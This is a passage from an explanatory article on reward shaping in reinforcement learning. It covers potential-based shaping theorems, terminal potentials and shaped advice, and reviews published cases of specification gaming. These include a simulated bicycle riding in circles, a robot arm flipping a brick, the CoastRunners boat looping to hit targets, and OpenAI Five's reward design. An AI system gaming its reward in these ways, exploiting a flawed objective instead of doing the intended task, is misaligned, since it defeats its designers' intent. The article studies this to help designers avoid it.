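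$$Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[R + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'} \big(Q^*(s',a') - \Phi(s')\big)\big]$$

The shaped reward is $R + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, so $Q^* - \Phi$ satisfies the Bellman equation of the shaped problem. With γ below 1, that equation has only one solution, so $Q^* - \Phi$ gives the shaped problem's optimal values.

Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s). If the potential is the cell number, then in cell 3 the values of finishing, waiting one step before finishing, and stepping back fall from 10, 9 and 8.1 to 7, 6 and 5.1. The differences between them stay the same, so the optimal advantages don't change. Values under policies that aren't optimal also fall by Φ(s), so a policy whose return is 0.1 below the best is still 0.1 below it after shaping. This is reassuring because training seldom reaches the exact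 optimum.

### What the converse does and doesn't say

Ng and colleagues also proved that the potential-based form is necessary, "unless further assumptions are made" about the environment. For any added term that depends on the state, the action and the next state but isn't a discounted difference of potentials, there is some environment in which adding the term changes which policies are optimal.

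The telescoping argument, run in reverse, shows roughly why. If every way of continuing from a state collected the same total added reward, the designer could define Φ(s) as minus that total, and the term would be potential-based. So if a term isn't potential-based, some state must have two continuations that collect different totals. In an environment where the agent has to choose between exactly those two, and the task reward slightly favours the one with less added reward, the added term reverses the choice.

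A bonus of 1 for every step to the right isn't potential-based, but it does no harm in the corridor because it is below the break-even point of 2.68. If the reward for reaching the goal is 3 instead of 10, finishing from cell 3 is worth 4 and pacing is worth 4.74, so the same bonus keeps the agent from the goal.

The converse therefore concerns what a designer can guarantee without knowing the environment, and does not imply that every other term is harmful. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that any non-trivial environment has harmless terms that no potential of the usual kind can produce. A designer can use such a term for a particular task after working out the break-even points, but must work them out again whenever the goal, the discount factor or the layout changes.

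### Why the potential must be zero at the end

When an episode ends, the term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ remains in the return. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows how this term can make an agent prefer the wrong ending. In the paper's example, an agent in a state with potential 0 can choose between two endings. One gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, and the other gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. With shaping, the returns are 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ, so the agent prefers the ending with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. Designers almost always use a much higher γ.

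The cup robot could have the same problem. Suppose its potential measures closeness to the sink, and the episode also ends if the cup breaks. A robot that smashes the cup on the rim of the sink ends the episode at nearly the highest potential and keeps the shaping reward it gained on the way. If the potential is 0 in every terminal state, the last step cancels that gain, whether or not the cup broke.

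In his 2010 thesis, Grześ had proposed setting the final step's shaping reward to zero instead. This only moves the problem back one step, because the robot would keep the potential of the state just before the end and could still choose between endings based on that potential.

The rule also applies when a time limit cuts an episode short. The state in which time runs out counts as terminal for that episode and needs a potential of 0, even if it keeps its normal potential when the agent passes through it in other episodes. Bahrpeyma adds that when a program learns the potential from data, the designer has to set the terminal potential to 0 explicitly, because the learning process doesn't ensure this.

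Grześ identifies one exception: without discounting, if every episode is sure to end in a goal state, the goal states can have any potential as long as they all have the same one. With discounting, even a shared nonzero potential causes trouble, because the leftover then depends on how long the agent took. This explains why adding the same number to every reward is harmless in endless tasks but not in tasks that end. With γ = 0.9, adding 1 to every reward is the same as giving every state a potential of −10, since 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1. That is ordinary potential-based shaping in an endless task, but in a task that ends, the terminal states have a potential of −10 too. The leftover after N steps is then $-10 \times 0.9^N$, a penalty that shrinks the longer the agent stalls.

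With several agents, a wrong terminal potential can create a new equilibrium, which is a combination of policies from which no agent gains by deviating alone. Grześ gives the example of a two-step game for two agents, with possible rewards of 10, 9 and −10. No equilibrium leads to −10, because the first agent can always choose the path to 9 instead. Adding a large enough potential to the −10 outcome creates an equilibrium that leads to it.

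### Shaping as a first guess

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, found that for a common class of algorithms, potential-based shaping has the same effect as choosing different starting values for the agent's estimates. Q-learning, the algorithm he analysed, keeps a table with an estimate $Q(s,a)$ for every state and action. After each step, it moves the entry for that state and action part of the way towards $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, where $r$ is the reward for that step.

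One such learner in the corridor receives the shaping reward and starts with a table of zeros. A second receives no shaping, but its entries for each state start at that state's potential. Both step from cell 1 to cell 2. The shaped learner's estimate was 0 and it received a shaping reward of 0.8, so its error is 0.8. The unshaped learner's estimate was 1 and the discounted value of the next state is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so its error is also 0.8. At the goal, the errors are 10 − 3 = 7 for the shaped learner and 10 + 0 − 3 = 7 for the unshaped one. (The 0 is the value that Q-learning assigns to any terminal state, which also shows why the terminal potential has to be 0.) Since both learners always make the same corrections, their tables keep differing by exactly Φ.

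They also behave identically if they choose actions by comparing the entries within a state, because adding the same number to all of those entries doesn't affect the choice. This covers most of the methods people use: always taking the highest-valued action, occasionally taking a random action instead, and choosing actions with probability proportional to the exponential of their value.

For such learners, a potential is a first guess about how good each state is, which experience gradually overwrites. A bad guess can slow learning but can't change the final result. Wiewiora concluded that a designer using a table may as well enter the guess as its starting values and leave the reward alone, and Sutton and Barto recommend the same. A neural network has no separate entries to fill in, and Bahrpeyma warns against assuming that the two methods are equivalent there.

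The ideal Φ is the optimal value function $V^*$, where $V^*(s)$ is the expected return from state s under the best policy. In the corridor, its values are 7.29, 8.1, 9 and 10 for cells 0 to 3. If Φ = $V^*$, the shaped reward for a step to the right from cell 0 is 0.9 × 8.1 − 7.29 = 0. Every other step along the direct route, including the last, also earns 0. Waiting in cell 3 earns −1, and stepping back from it earns −1.9. These immediate rewards are again the optimal advantages, so the agent can find the best action by looking one step ahead. Parr notes that value iteration, a standard method for computing optimal values when the environment is known, would finish after a single pass.

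A designer who knew $V^*$ would have no need for training, so in practice Φ is an estimate of it. For a grid in which every step costs 1 and a move succeeds about 80% of the time, Ng and colleagues used minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. For a task with subgoals, they based Φ on the number of subgoals the agent had yet to reach. A potential can therefore express partial credit as well as distance. The agent receives the credit when it reaches a subgoal and loses it if it undoes the subgoal.

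### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to revise the potential as training goes on. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that this is safe if the shaping term is

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi_{t+1}(s') - \Phi_t(s),$$

where $\Phi_t$ is the potential in force when the agent arrived in $s$ and $\Phi_{t+1}$ the one in force when it arrives in $s'$. The agent then loses, on leaving a state, exactly the amount it gained on entering, even if the designer has changed the number in the meantime. The sum telescopes as before.

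The timing is easy to get wrong, because many algorithms store past steps and learn from them again later. Suppose the agent stored a step from cell 2 to cell 3 when the potential was the cell number, and the designer has since doubled all the potentials. The original shaping reward was 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 0.7. Recomputing both terms with the new potential gives 0.9 × 6 − 4 = 1.4, which is also a valid potential-based reward. Recomputing only the term for cell 3 gives 0.9 × 6 − 2 = 3.4, and Bahrpeyma explains that the cancellation then fails. Even if the algorithm recomputes both terms, its learning target changes whenever the potential does, and Devlin and Kudenko's theorem doesn't cover how well an algorithm copes with that.

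### Turning arbitrary advice into a potential

Potentials describe states, but people often want to give advice about actions. Wiewiora and others allowed for this in 2003 with potentials that depend on both the state and the action. This shaping lowers the values of different actions by different amounts, so the agent has to add each action's potential back to its value before comparing them.

Such potentials are awkward to write. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of an expert who wants to encourage one action in two neighbouring states. If the expert gives that action a potential of 1 in both states and there is no discounting, the shaping reward for moving from one state to the other is 1 − 1 = 0, so the advice is lost.

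Harutyunyan and colleagues let the expert write any reward function $R^\dagger$ and had a program find the potential. While the agent learns the task, a second learner estimates the value of the agent's behaviour under the reward $-R^\dagger$, and its current estimates serve as a changing potential. Once the estimates settle, they satisfy $\Phi(s,a) = -R^\dagger(s,a) + \gamma\Phi(s',a')$ on average, so the shaping reward $\gamma\Phi(s',a') - \Phi(s,a)$ equals $R^\dagger$. The researchers also argued that the added rewards sum to $-\Phi_0(s,a)$, the negative of the potential at the very start. If the estimates start at 0, that sum is 0, and the optimal policy should not change.

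The two claims can't both be true. If the agent ends up receiving the expert's full reward, whatever it is, the method amounts to adding an arbitrary term, and the converse theorem rules out a general guarantee for arbitrary terms. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) identified the mistake. The sum equals $-\Phi_0$ only when it starts from the first state and action of training. When it starts at a later step $t$, it equals $-\Phi_t$, and by then the estimates are no longer 0.

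The original experiments used only helpful advice, so the flaw didn't show up. Behboudian and colleagues built a two-by-two grid in which reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, and an "expert" gives a reward of 1 for moves away from the goal. Over 50 runs, the 2015 method didn't converge to the shortest route, even with more exploration. It did converge when the agent added the current potential back before choosing an action. But with good advice, the corrected method learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. Advice that is always positive makes the potential more and more negative, so adding back the latest value subtracts more than the shaping ever gave the agent.

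Their replacement does not change the reward. The agent learns the task values and the advice values separately and chooses actions using a weighted mixture of the two, with the weight on the advice falling steadily to zero. The agent found the best route despite the bad expert and learned faster with the good one. However, the best results came from fading out bad advice over 5 episodes and good advice over 50, and a designer who already knew whether the advice was good would have little need for protection against bad advice.

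### Bonuses that the agent repays

Another way to make a bonus safe is to take it back before the episode ends. If the agent receives a bonus at step $t$ and the episode ends at step $N$, the reward function subtracts $\gamma^{t-N}$ times the bonus at step $N$, which after discounting exactly cancels the bonus. The amount still to be subtracted is then a potential, and subtracting all of it at the end is the same as setting the terminal potential to 0.

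*ELLA* (Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh, 2021) applied this idea to agents that follow instructions in a grid world, such as "put the red ball next to the green key". The agent earns a small bonus the first time it completes a simpler instruction that seems relevant, such as going to the red ball. If it completes the whole task, *ELLA* subtracts all of its bonuses on the last step, but if it fails, it keeps them. Mirchandani and colleagues chose to leave the bonuses in place after failure because most early attempts fail, and subtracting them would give those attempts a return of zero, as if there had been no bonuses.

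To stop the agent from failing on purpose, they require each bonus λ to satisfy

$$\lambda < \frac{\gamma^H r_H}{n},$$

where $H$ is the time limit, $r_H$ the reward for finishing at the last moment, and $n$ the number of simpler instructions. Even an agent that collects every bonus and fails then earns less than one that succeeds as late as possible. In their single-room task, with γ = 0.99, a limit of 128 steps, 36 simpler instructions and a reward of 2 for finishing at the last moment (20 is the most an agent can get), λ would have to be below about 0.015. A designer who knows how long the task should take can justify a larger bonus.

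Their proof compares an agent that solves the task with one that doesn't, and doesn't cover agents that succeed only some of the time. Suppose that success pays 10, there is no discounting, and each of ten subtasks has a bonus of 0.5, well below the limit of 1. Plan A goes straight for the task and succeeds 80% of the time, for an expected return of 8. Plan B first completes eight subtasks, which uses up time, and succeeds 70% of the time. It earns an average of 7 from its successes. It also keeps 4 in bonuses on the 30% of attempts that fail, which adds 1.2 and brings its expected return to 8.2. The agent therefore prefers plan B, even though it fails more often. If the agent had to repay the bonuses after failures too, plan B would be worth 7.

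Cancelling exploration bonuses in full at the end of an episode can cause problems when episodes are long. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) introduced this method for exploration bonuses, which reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar states. Forbes and colleagues later tested it on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which rewards are so rare that agents depend on such bonuses. They found that none of three corrections did better than leaving the bonus uncorrected: cancelling it at the end, cancelling it after a fixed delay, or using Behboudian and colleagues' fading method. The size of the cancelling penalty may be part of the reason. Later rewards are discounted, so the penalty must be larger than the bonus it cancels. With γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 after 500 steps takes a penalty of about 152, which the agent receives in a single step, long after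 the action that earned the bonus.

Forbes and colleagues' method adjusts a bonus only if it would make an inferior action look best or a best action look inferior, based on the agent's estimates of future task reward and future bonuses. This worked better than the uncorrected bonus in *Montezuma's Revenge*. The exact version needs the true optimal values, but a real agent has only its own estimates.

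### A wrong task reward stays wrong

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes this kind of shaping as something an agent cannot "hack" once it has converged to an optimal policy. That is true of the added term, but the theorem does not guarantee that the task reward itself is good.

In Knox's self-driving car example, the reward function ranks driving with a one-in-ten chance of a crash above staying parked. Shaping with any potential Φ lowers both returns by Φ(s₀), so driving still scores 4 points more than staying parked.

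The same happens if a bad shaping term is already part of the reward. Suppose the corridor has a bonus of 3 for every step to the right, and another designer adds the cell number as a potential to stop the pacing. From cell 3, pacing was worth 14.2 and finishing 13. The potential lowers both by 3, to 11.2 and 10, so pacing is still worth more. The designer has to take out the old bonus to remove the incentive.

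Knox notes that most reward functions already have shaping mixed in. The theorem preserves the optimal policies of whatever the designer counts as the task reward, even if that reward contains mistakes.

An accurate potential can lead the agent to the mistake sooner. With the bonus of 3 in place, the optimal value of cell 3 is 14.2, which comes from pacing. If a designer, or a program that learns potentials, estimates this value correctly and uses it as Φ, stepping back from cell 3 earns 0 and stepping into the goal earns 13 − 14.2 = −1.2.

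## Case reports from robots and games

Writers on shaping often cite four cases in which designers met these problems in practice: a simulated bicycle, a soccer robot, a robot arm that stacks toy bricks, and a racing boat in a video game. The details have changed in retelling, and they matter because they determine which term was at fault and what would have fixed it.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

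In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) tried to train an agent to balance on a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't penalize it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Toryn Klassen's slides on the theorem of Ng and colleagues quote Randløv and Alstrøm's account of this.

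Like the agent in the corridor, the bicycle gets a bonus for moving closer to the goal and no penalty for moving away. Suppose the bonus is proportional to the distance gained and the goal is far away. On each circular lap of radius $r$, the bicycle rides $2\pi r$ metres, getting $2r$ metres closer to the goal and then $2r$ metres farther away. It earns the bonus for about 0.32 metres of progress per metre ridden, whatever the radius. Riding straight to the goal earns about three times as much per metre, but the bonus stops when the bicycle arrives.

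The natural fix is to penalize the agent for riding away from the goal, so that the gains and losses on each lap cancel. The abstract of Randløv and Alstrøm's paper reports that they solved the combined task of balancing and riding to the goal, so the circling was only a stage in their work.

Later versions of the story differ. Marklund and colleagues describe the bicycle as circling the goal "at varying distances". The distance has to vary because a bicycle that stayed at a constant distance from the goal would earn nothing for progress. The failure is also different, since an agent that circles the goal has found it, while the original agent stayed near where it started.

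In Parr's version, the extra reward is for balancing, and the agent may go in circles because turning towards the goal risks a fall. This reward is a survival bonus, and a penalty for riding away from the goal would not remove it. Parr suggests adjusting the relative sizes of the rewards, but says this is tricky in practice. *CycleRL* (2026) also uses a survival bonus, training a controller for an autonomous bicycle with a constant reward for every time step it stays in operation. It gives larger weights to the rewards for matching the commanded speed and heading, to keep the agent from settling on a "stand-still" policy.

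### The soccer robot without a source

Parr's slides also include a soccer robot whose task is to score goals. The designer adds a reward for getting the ball. Because this reward is a repeatable event bonus, the robot "vibrates" against the ball, touching it over and over, and never tries to score. Parr doesn't name a source for the example.

People usually link the story of the vibrating soccer robot to David Andre and Astro Teller, who entered a team in the simulator league of the RoboCup-98 robot soccer competition. *Evolving Team Darwin United* (Andre and Teller, 1999) describes that team but mentions no vibrating player. The players were simulated, not physical robots, and Andre and Teller produced them by genetic programming, which recombines and mutates the programs that score best, rather than by reinforcement learning. If one of their players did vibrate, it was probably in an earlier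 or separate experiment. Without a first-hand account, the story is a useful illustration but weak evidence.

The paper does describe a scoring scheme under which vibrating would hardly pay. It ranks six kinds of success and scales them so that each outweighs all the lesser ones combined:

| Kind of success | Approximate scale |
|---|---|
| Getting near the ball | 0.001 |
| Kicking the ball | 0.01 |
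| Keeping the ball out of one's own half | 0.1 |
| Turning and running at least once | 0.1 to 1 |
| Scoring goals | 1 per goal |
| Winning the match | 20 more than a draw |

A player that kicked the ball a thousand times would gain at most about 0.01. Andre and Teller stress that the lesser terms have no appreciable effect once a team learns to score. Until then, those terms are nearly all that distinguishes one team from another, so a team that had never scored could still do relatively well by kicking the ball repeatedly.

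The opponents also became harder in stages. A team first had to score on an empty field within 30 seconds, then against players that stood still and kicked the ball away, and then against the 1997 champions. Andre and Teller seeded the first generation with simple routines for running to the ball and kicking it, because these were very slow to evolve. The finished team won one game, lost one and drew one at the competition, and 17 teams placed above it.

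More recent soccer robots have similar safeguards. In *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), scoring has a weight of 1,000 and speed towards the ball a weight of 0.05. A robot approaching the ball at a speed of 1 would need 20,000 steps to earn as much as it would from one goal. *Learning Agile Striker Skills for Humanoid Soccer Robots from Noisy Sensory Input* (2025) caps the reward for ball speed at 6 so that the agent can't exploit it by making the ball go excessively fast. The robot can still collect this reward repeatedly, but that suits the task, because the training set-up makes it find, approach and kick the ball again and again.

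### The arm that flipped the brick

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. Each episode lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. The arm learned nothing when it was rewarded only for the finished stack, so they added partial credit. At each step the arm could earn 0.125 for having its fingers around the brick, 0.25 for a grasp, and 1 for a completed stack. Two more terms rose smoothly as the fingers approached the brick and as the held brick approached the other one.

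The program counted a grasp when the brick was at least 3 centimetres above the table, since a brick at that height was assumed to be in the arm's grip. But at one stage of the design, it measured the grasping reward from the wrong point on the brick. The arm could raise that point by flipping the brick, so it did that instead of picking the brick up. The fix is to measure from a point that flipping can't raise.

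Krakovna and colleagues, who like Popov's team worked at DeepMind, made the flip famous. They describe the agent's reward as the height of the brick's bottom face, and use the case to show how hard it is to specify a final outcome. They suggest requiring that the top face be above the bottom face and that the bottom face line up with the top of the other brick. However, Popov and colleagues trace the flip to the intermediate reward for grasping, so a better definition of a finished stack would still have left the agent with a reward for flipping.

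Popov and colleagues list two more failures. Sometimes the arm learned a grasp that was unsuitable for stacking. In other cases it kept holding the brick instead of stacking it, because letting go ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began.

With the published values, holding the brick indefinitely isn't the best policy, though it resembles waiting beside the goal in the corridor. The stacking reward continues for as long as the bricks stay stacked. With rewards only for grasping and stacking, an arm that holds the brick for all 150 steps gets at most 37.5, while one that completes the stack by step 50 gets about 100 from the stack alone. The trained arms that performed the task reliably had average returns above 100.

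The arm has difficulty learning to let go. With 100 steps left, it is guaranteed a reward of 25 if it keeps holding the brick. If it lets go, it gets about 100 if the brick lands properly and nothing if the brick falls, assuming it can't pick the brick up again. Letting go therefore increases the expected reward only if more than one attempt in four succeeds, and an arm that hasn't learned to aim will succeed much less often. A designer who checked only the optimal policy would approve this reward function, but training would get stuck.

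When Popov and colleagues rewarded only grasping and stacking, the arm learned to grasp, but very slowly. With an extra reward for reaching the brick, it learned to grasp much sooner but still did not learn to stack. It learned the whole task only when they also added smooth terms that guided the fingers to the brick and the held brick to the stacking position. In 1,000 trials from random starts, the trained policy succeeded 95.5% of the time.

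The researchers also trained the arm without partial credit. They started training episodes at random points along the path of a controller that could already do the task, so the arm was sometimes only moments from success. With these starts, the arm learned within a million steps from only the reward for the finished stack. Learning from scratch with shaping took up to ten million. However, the method requires a controller or a human demonstrator that can already stack bricks.

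### The boat that didn't finish the race

OpenAI's post *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes training an agent on a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. Players score points by hitting targets along the route and earn nothing directly for progress round the course, even though most people would say the aim is to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. The researchers used the score as the reward because they assumed it would reflect how well the boat raced.

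The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just after they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20% higher on average than human players. According to OpenAI, a boat that completes the course in the normal way can't score as high. Unlike with the arm that kept holding its brick, more training would not have changed this behavior, because circling earned more under the written reward than finishing did.

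Krakovna and colleagues call the targets a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy. OpenAI describes them as the source of the game's own score, which the researchers used unchanged. These descriptions are hard to reconcile, because a shaping reward is added to another reward, and OpenAI's account mentions no separate reward for finishing.

The repair depends on whether the targets count as partial credit. If they were added to a reward for finishing, a designer could replace them with a potential-based term, and the reward for finishing would determine the best policy. But if the score is the entire reward, removing the targets leaves the agent nothing to learn from, so the designer first has to write a reward for finishing. In either case, the loop depends on targets that reappear. Rewarding each target only once per episode would remove the reason to stay in the lagoon, but it would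 not by itself give the agent a reason to finish.

DeepMind's reading makes some sense, since the game's makers laid out the targets along the route. But human players already want to win the race, so the targets are an extra incentive for them, while the agent's only incentive was the score.

In its post, OpenAI suggests three remedies: letting the agent imitate human players, having people rate its behaviour, and inferring a "common sense" reward from many similar games. OpenAI doesn't report testing any of them on the boat. It also warns that rewards inferred from other games could be wrong. For example, an agent trained on games with a small penalty for leaving the road might learn that leaving the road doesn't matter much, even where the stakes are higher.

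### Why these cases can't give a failure rate

By 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had collected about 60 examples of specification gaming from existing lists and from contributions by other researchers. According to a comment on *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a forum post about the collection, recent attention had brought in a number of new submissions. The length of the list therefore depends on publicity as well as on how often agents fail. The list also leaves out reward functions that worked, so it can't be used to estimate how often reward functions fail.

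The brick-stacking paper shows the same selection on a small scale. It reports three failures in one sentence, but DeepMind's post includes only the flip. The flip is much more entertaining to watch than a grasp at an awkward angle, though both are equally failures of the reward.

Reporting bias also hides some failures, because a designer who notices a bad term during development usually fixes it and may never mention it. *CycleRL* warns about a stand-still policy in one sentence, and the cap on ball speed in the striker's reward also gets one sentence. Neither makes clear whether the designers had seen the failure or only expected it. The published cases therefore can't establish whether failures are more or less common than they appear.

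One good case is enough, however, to prove that an agent can fail in a particular way. The bicycle, brick and boat accounts all come from people who ran the experiments, and each links the behaviour to a particular source of reward. Designers therefore have specific things to check, such as whether an agent earns reward for undoing and repeating its progress.

### Hand-written rewards that worked: OpenAI Five

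Hand-written partial credit can also work on a very large scale. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2. In the game, two teams of five characters each try to destroy the main building in the other team's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes and involves about 20,000 decisions. After ten months of training against itself, OpenAI Five beat the world champions 2–0 in April 2019. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, although human players abandoned 3,140 of the games it won.

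Its reward function had more than twenty hand-set terms, including these:

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | every hero on the team |
| Destroying a first-tier tower | 2.25 | every hero on the team |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | the hero who gained it |
| Dying | −1 | the hero who died |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | the hero who made the kill |
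| Each second in the wrong part of the map | −0.15 | the hero concerned |

The designers chose the rewards at the start, using their knowledge of the game, and made only minor changes later. They penalized killing an enemy to correct for double counting, because a kill also brings a lot of gold and experience, which are already rewarded.

In theory, this reward function has some of the same weaknesses as the others. It gives more reward for destroying a barracks or gaining 1,000 gold than for winning. Heroes also keep the reward for gold after they spend or lose it, so the term is as one-sided as the bicycle's bonus. Berner and colleagues modelled the rewards loosely on potential-based shaping, but they state that its guarantees don't apply.

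Two corrections reduce the reward for prolonging a game to collect gold. Each hero's reward is reduced by the average reward of the enemy heroes, so if both teams collect gold at the same rate, neither gains any reward from it. Every reward except the one for winning also shrinks by 40% every ten minutes. After 45 minutes, destroying a barracks earns only 0.6, while winning still earns 5. Collecting gold at a steady rate forever from that point would earn less reward than two minutes of collecting it at the start. Berner and colleagues shrank the rewards for a different reason. Heroes grow so powerful late in the game that training would otherwise concentrate on the final stages.

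The rewards for each hero also changed during training. A setting called *team spirit*, τ, determined how far teammates shared their rewards:

$$r_i = (1 - \tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\bar\rho$$

Here $\rho_i$ is what hero $i$ earned, $\bar\rho$ is the team's average, and $r_i$ is the reward the hero receives. Beginners learned fastest with τ = 0, when each hero was rewarded only for its own actions. At a medium level of skill, τ = 0.5 worked better. The designers ultimately wanted τ = 1, because only the team's success matters, so they raised it to that value during training.

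OpenAI Five did develop at least one bad habit. At one stage, all five heroes stayed together on one of the three main paths across the map and fought anyone who came near. This brought more reward in the short term but left the resources on the other paths uncollected. The designers then assigned heroes to paths at random, subtracting 0.15 from their reward for every second they spent elsewhere. At that rate, before the time adjustment, 33 seconds in the wrong place cancel the reward for a win. When the designers later compared training with and without this rule, it made little difference, so it may have been unnecessary.

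Berner and colleagues also tried a small training run with a reward only for winning or losing. They measured skill on a scale where random play scores 0 and the version that beat the world champions scores 254. The win-only agent reached 155, while a hand-written program that could beat beginners scored about 100. The agent needed much more practice than one trained with the full reward. It was weaker at the start of games but had learned to coordinate fights later on. They found its success surprising. One likely reason is that somebody wins every completed game, so an agent that plays against itself, unlike the brick-stacking arm, sees plenty of successes even when it performs badly.

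However, the two agents also had different time horizons, about an hour for the win-only agent (γ = 0.99996) and about three minutes for the agent with the full reward. OpenAI Five made 7.5 decisions per second, so a win half an hour later is 13,500 steps away. The three-minute horizon discounts the reward of 5 for that win to about 0.0002, while the one-hour horizon keeps more than half its value. So early in a game, the agent with the full reward was learning almost entirely from partial credit. It still learned to win because the things its designers chose to reward usually lead to winning.

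Even so, the reward and the task metric didn't match perfectly. While investigating a failed update, a team member discovered that after 128 of the network's learned values were set to zero, it won about 55% of games against the previous version. The total shaped reward hardly changed, which Berner and colleagues believe is why training had not produced the improvement. Under the published weights, winning 55% of games instead of 50% adds only 0.5 per game to a hero's average reward, less than a quarter of what the hero gets for a single first-tier tower.

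## Controlled experiments that change only the shaping

OpenAI Five's win-only agent differed from the main agent in time horizon as well as reward, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of the shaping. In a small simulated world, researchers can train dozens of agents with the same algorithm on the same task and change only the shaping. Such experiments can also test whether shaping helps agents find an optimal policy sooner. The theorem on potential-based shaping guarantees only that the optimal policies stay the same, and *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily.

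### The grid experiments of 1999

Ng and colleagues tested their distance potential on a square grid without walls, where an agent travels from one corner to the opposite one. Every step gives a reward of −1, and there is no discounting. They divided the distance by 0.8 because some moves go in an unintended direction, so an agent heading for the goal gets only about 0.8 cells closer per step. On average, shaping then adds 1 to the reward for a move towards the goal, for a total of 0, while a move away totals −2. The agent can learn this difference from single steps, long before it first reaches the goal. They also tried a potential half as large, which changes the average totals to −0.5 for a move towards the goal and −1.5 for a move away.

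In another task, the agent had to pick up four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The potential was

$$\Phi = -\frac{5 - n - 0.5}{5}\,t,$$

where $n$ is the number of flags collected so far and $t$ is an estimate of how many steps the goal takes to reach. Each flag raises the potential by a fifth of $t$, so the credit for a flag is roughly the number of steps it saves. The 0.5 allows for the agent being, on average, halfway to the next flag.

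The shaped agents learned faster. Ng and colleagues presented the gains as learning curves and gave no single figure for the speed-up. Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, objected that work of this kind had largely not analysed which shaping speeds up learning and which delays it. These grids were also an easy test because they had no walls. The distance to the goal was therefore the length of the shortest path, so a higher potential always meant a shorter path to the goal.

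Laud and DeJong's own explanation was the *reward horizon*, the number of decisions an agent has to make before it gets accurate feedback. They trained a simulated two-legged walker with a shaping reward that worked well, and varied how long the walker had to wait for it. With shaping after every action, the walker took 1,400 episodes to reach an average distance of 11 metres. It took 2,700 with shaping after every fifth action, 4,500 after every fifteenth, and 7,000 with none. The walker received the average of the shaping rewards over each interval, not their sum, so walkers that waited longer also got less shaping in total, which may account for part of the slowdown.

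### Getting stuck near the goal

A distance reward can fail even when reaching the goal earns the highest reward. In *Keeping Your Distance*, Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019) gave an agent 1 if its episode ended at the goal and minus its remaining distance if it ended anywhere else, so no other ending scored as high as the goal. But in a maze, agents trained with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, settled in a corridor along the top and did not reach the goal in any of five runs. To get out, they would first have had to move away from the goal, and each small change in that direction lowered their reward. They were stuck at a *local optimum*, a policy that scores higher than every slightly different policy but lower than the best one.

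A distance-based reward can create a local optimum even without walls. In another task, the agent moved around a 13-by-13 grid of pixels, all initially off, and had to switch on the ones that made up a given picture. The distance was the number of wrong pixels, and the agent could succeed without ever increasing it. But an untrained agent presses the switch more or less at random, and most of the pixels it turns on should have stayed off, so it soon learned not to press the switch. Similarly, agents that had to build a structure out of blocks in the game *Minecraft* stopped placing blocks within about 1,000 episodes.

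Trott and colleagues addressed the problem by running two attempts from the same start and rewarding each for ending far from where the other ended. If both attempts end in the same corridor, ending there earns less reward. With this change, the agent found the goal in all five runs of the maze.

The original reward was not potential-based, and the agent mostly received it at the end of the episode. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) point out in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* that this makes the failures hard to interpret, because they could result from measuring distance in a straight line or from the way the agent received the reward.

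### Straight lines, shortest paths and a one-sided bonus

To separate the two, Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained 160 agents, ten per condition, all with the same PPO settings. They preregistered the study, meaning they fixed the conditions, measurements and main statistical tests before running it. This keeps researchers from picking whichever comparison looks best afterwards.

The agent has to cross a 9-by-9 grid from one corner to the opposite one, through the single opening in a line that divides the grid. The line is a wall in one task and lava in the other, where stepping into the lava ends the episode with no task reward. The map changes every episode. The agent has no memory and sees only a 7-by-7 or 5-by-5 patch of cells from its own position. It earns close to 1 for reaching the goal quickly and less for reaching it slowly. The discount factor is 0.99, and each episode is limited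 to 324 steps.

The *straight-line potential* is minus the straight-line distance to the goal, divided by that distance at the start. The *shortest-path potential* is calculated the same way, but uses the number of moves needed to reach the goal around walls and lava. Both are −1 at the start and approach 0 near the goal, and the shaping reward for each follows the exact potential-based formula. As a control, some agents instead got a *one-sided bonus* equal to any increase in the straight-line potential, with no penalty for a decrease.

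The main measure was the area under the success curve, which is roughly the average success rate over training. An agent that learns early scores close to 1, and one that never learns scores 0.

| Task and view | No shaping | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential | One-sided bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7×7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.00 |
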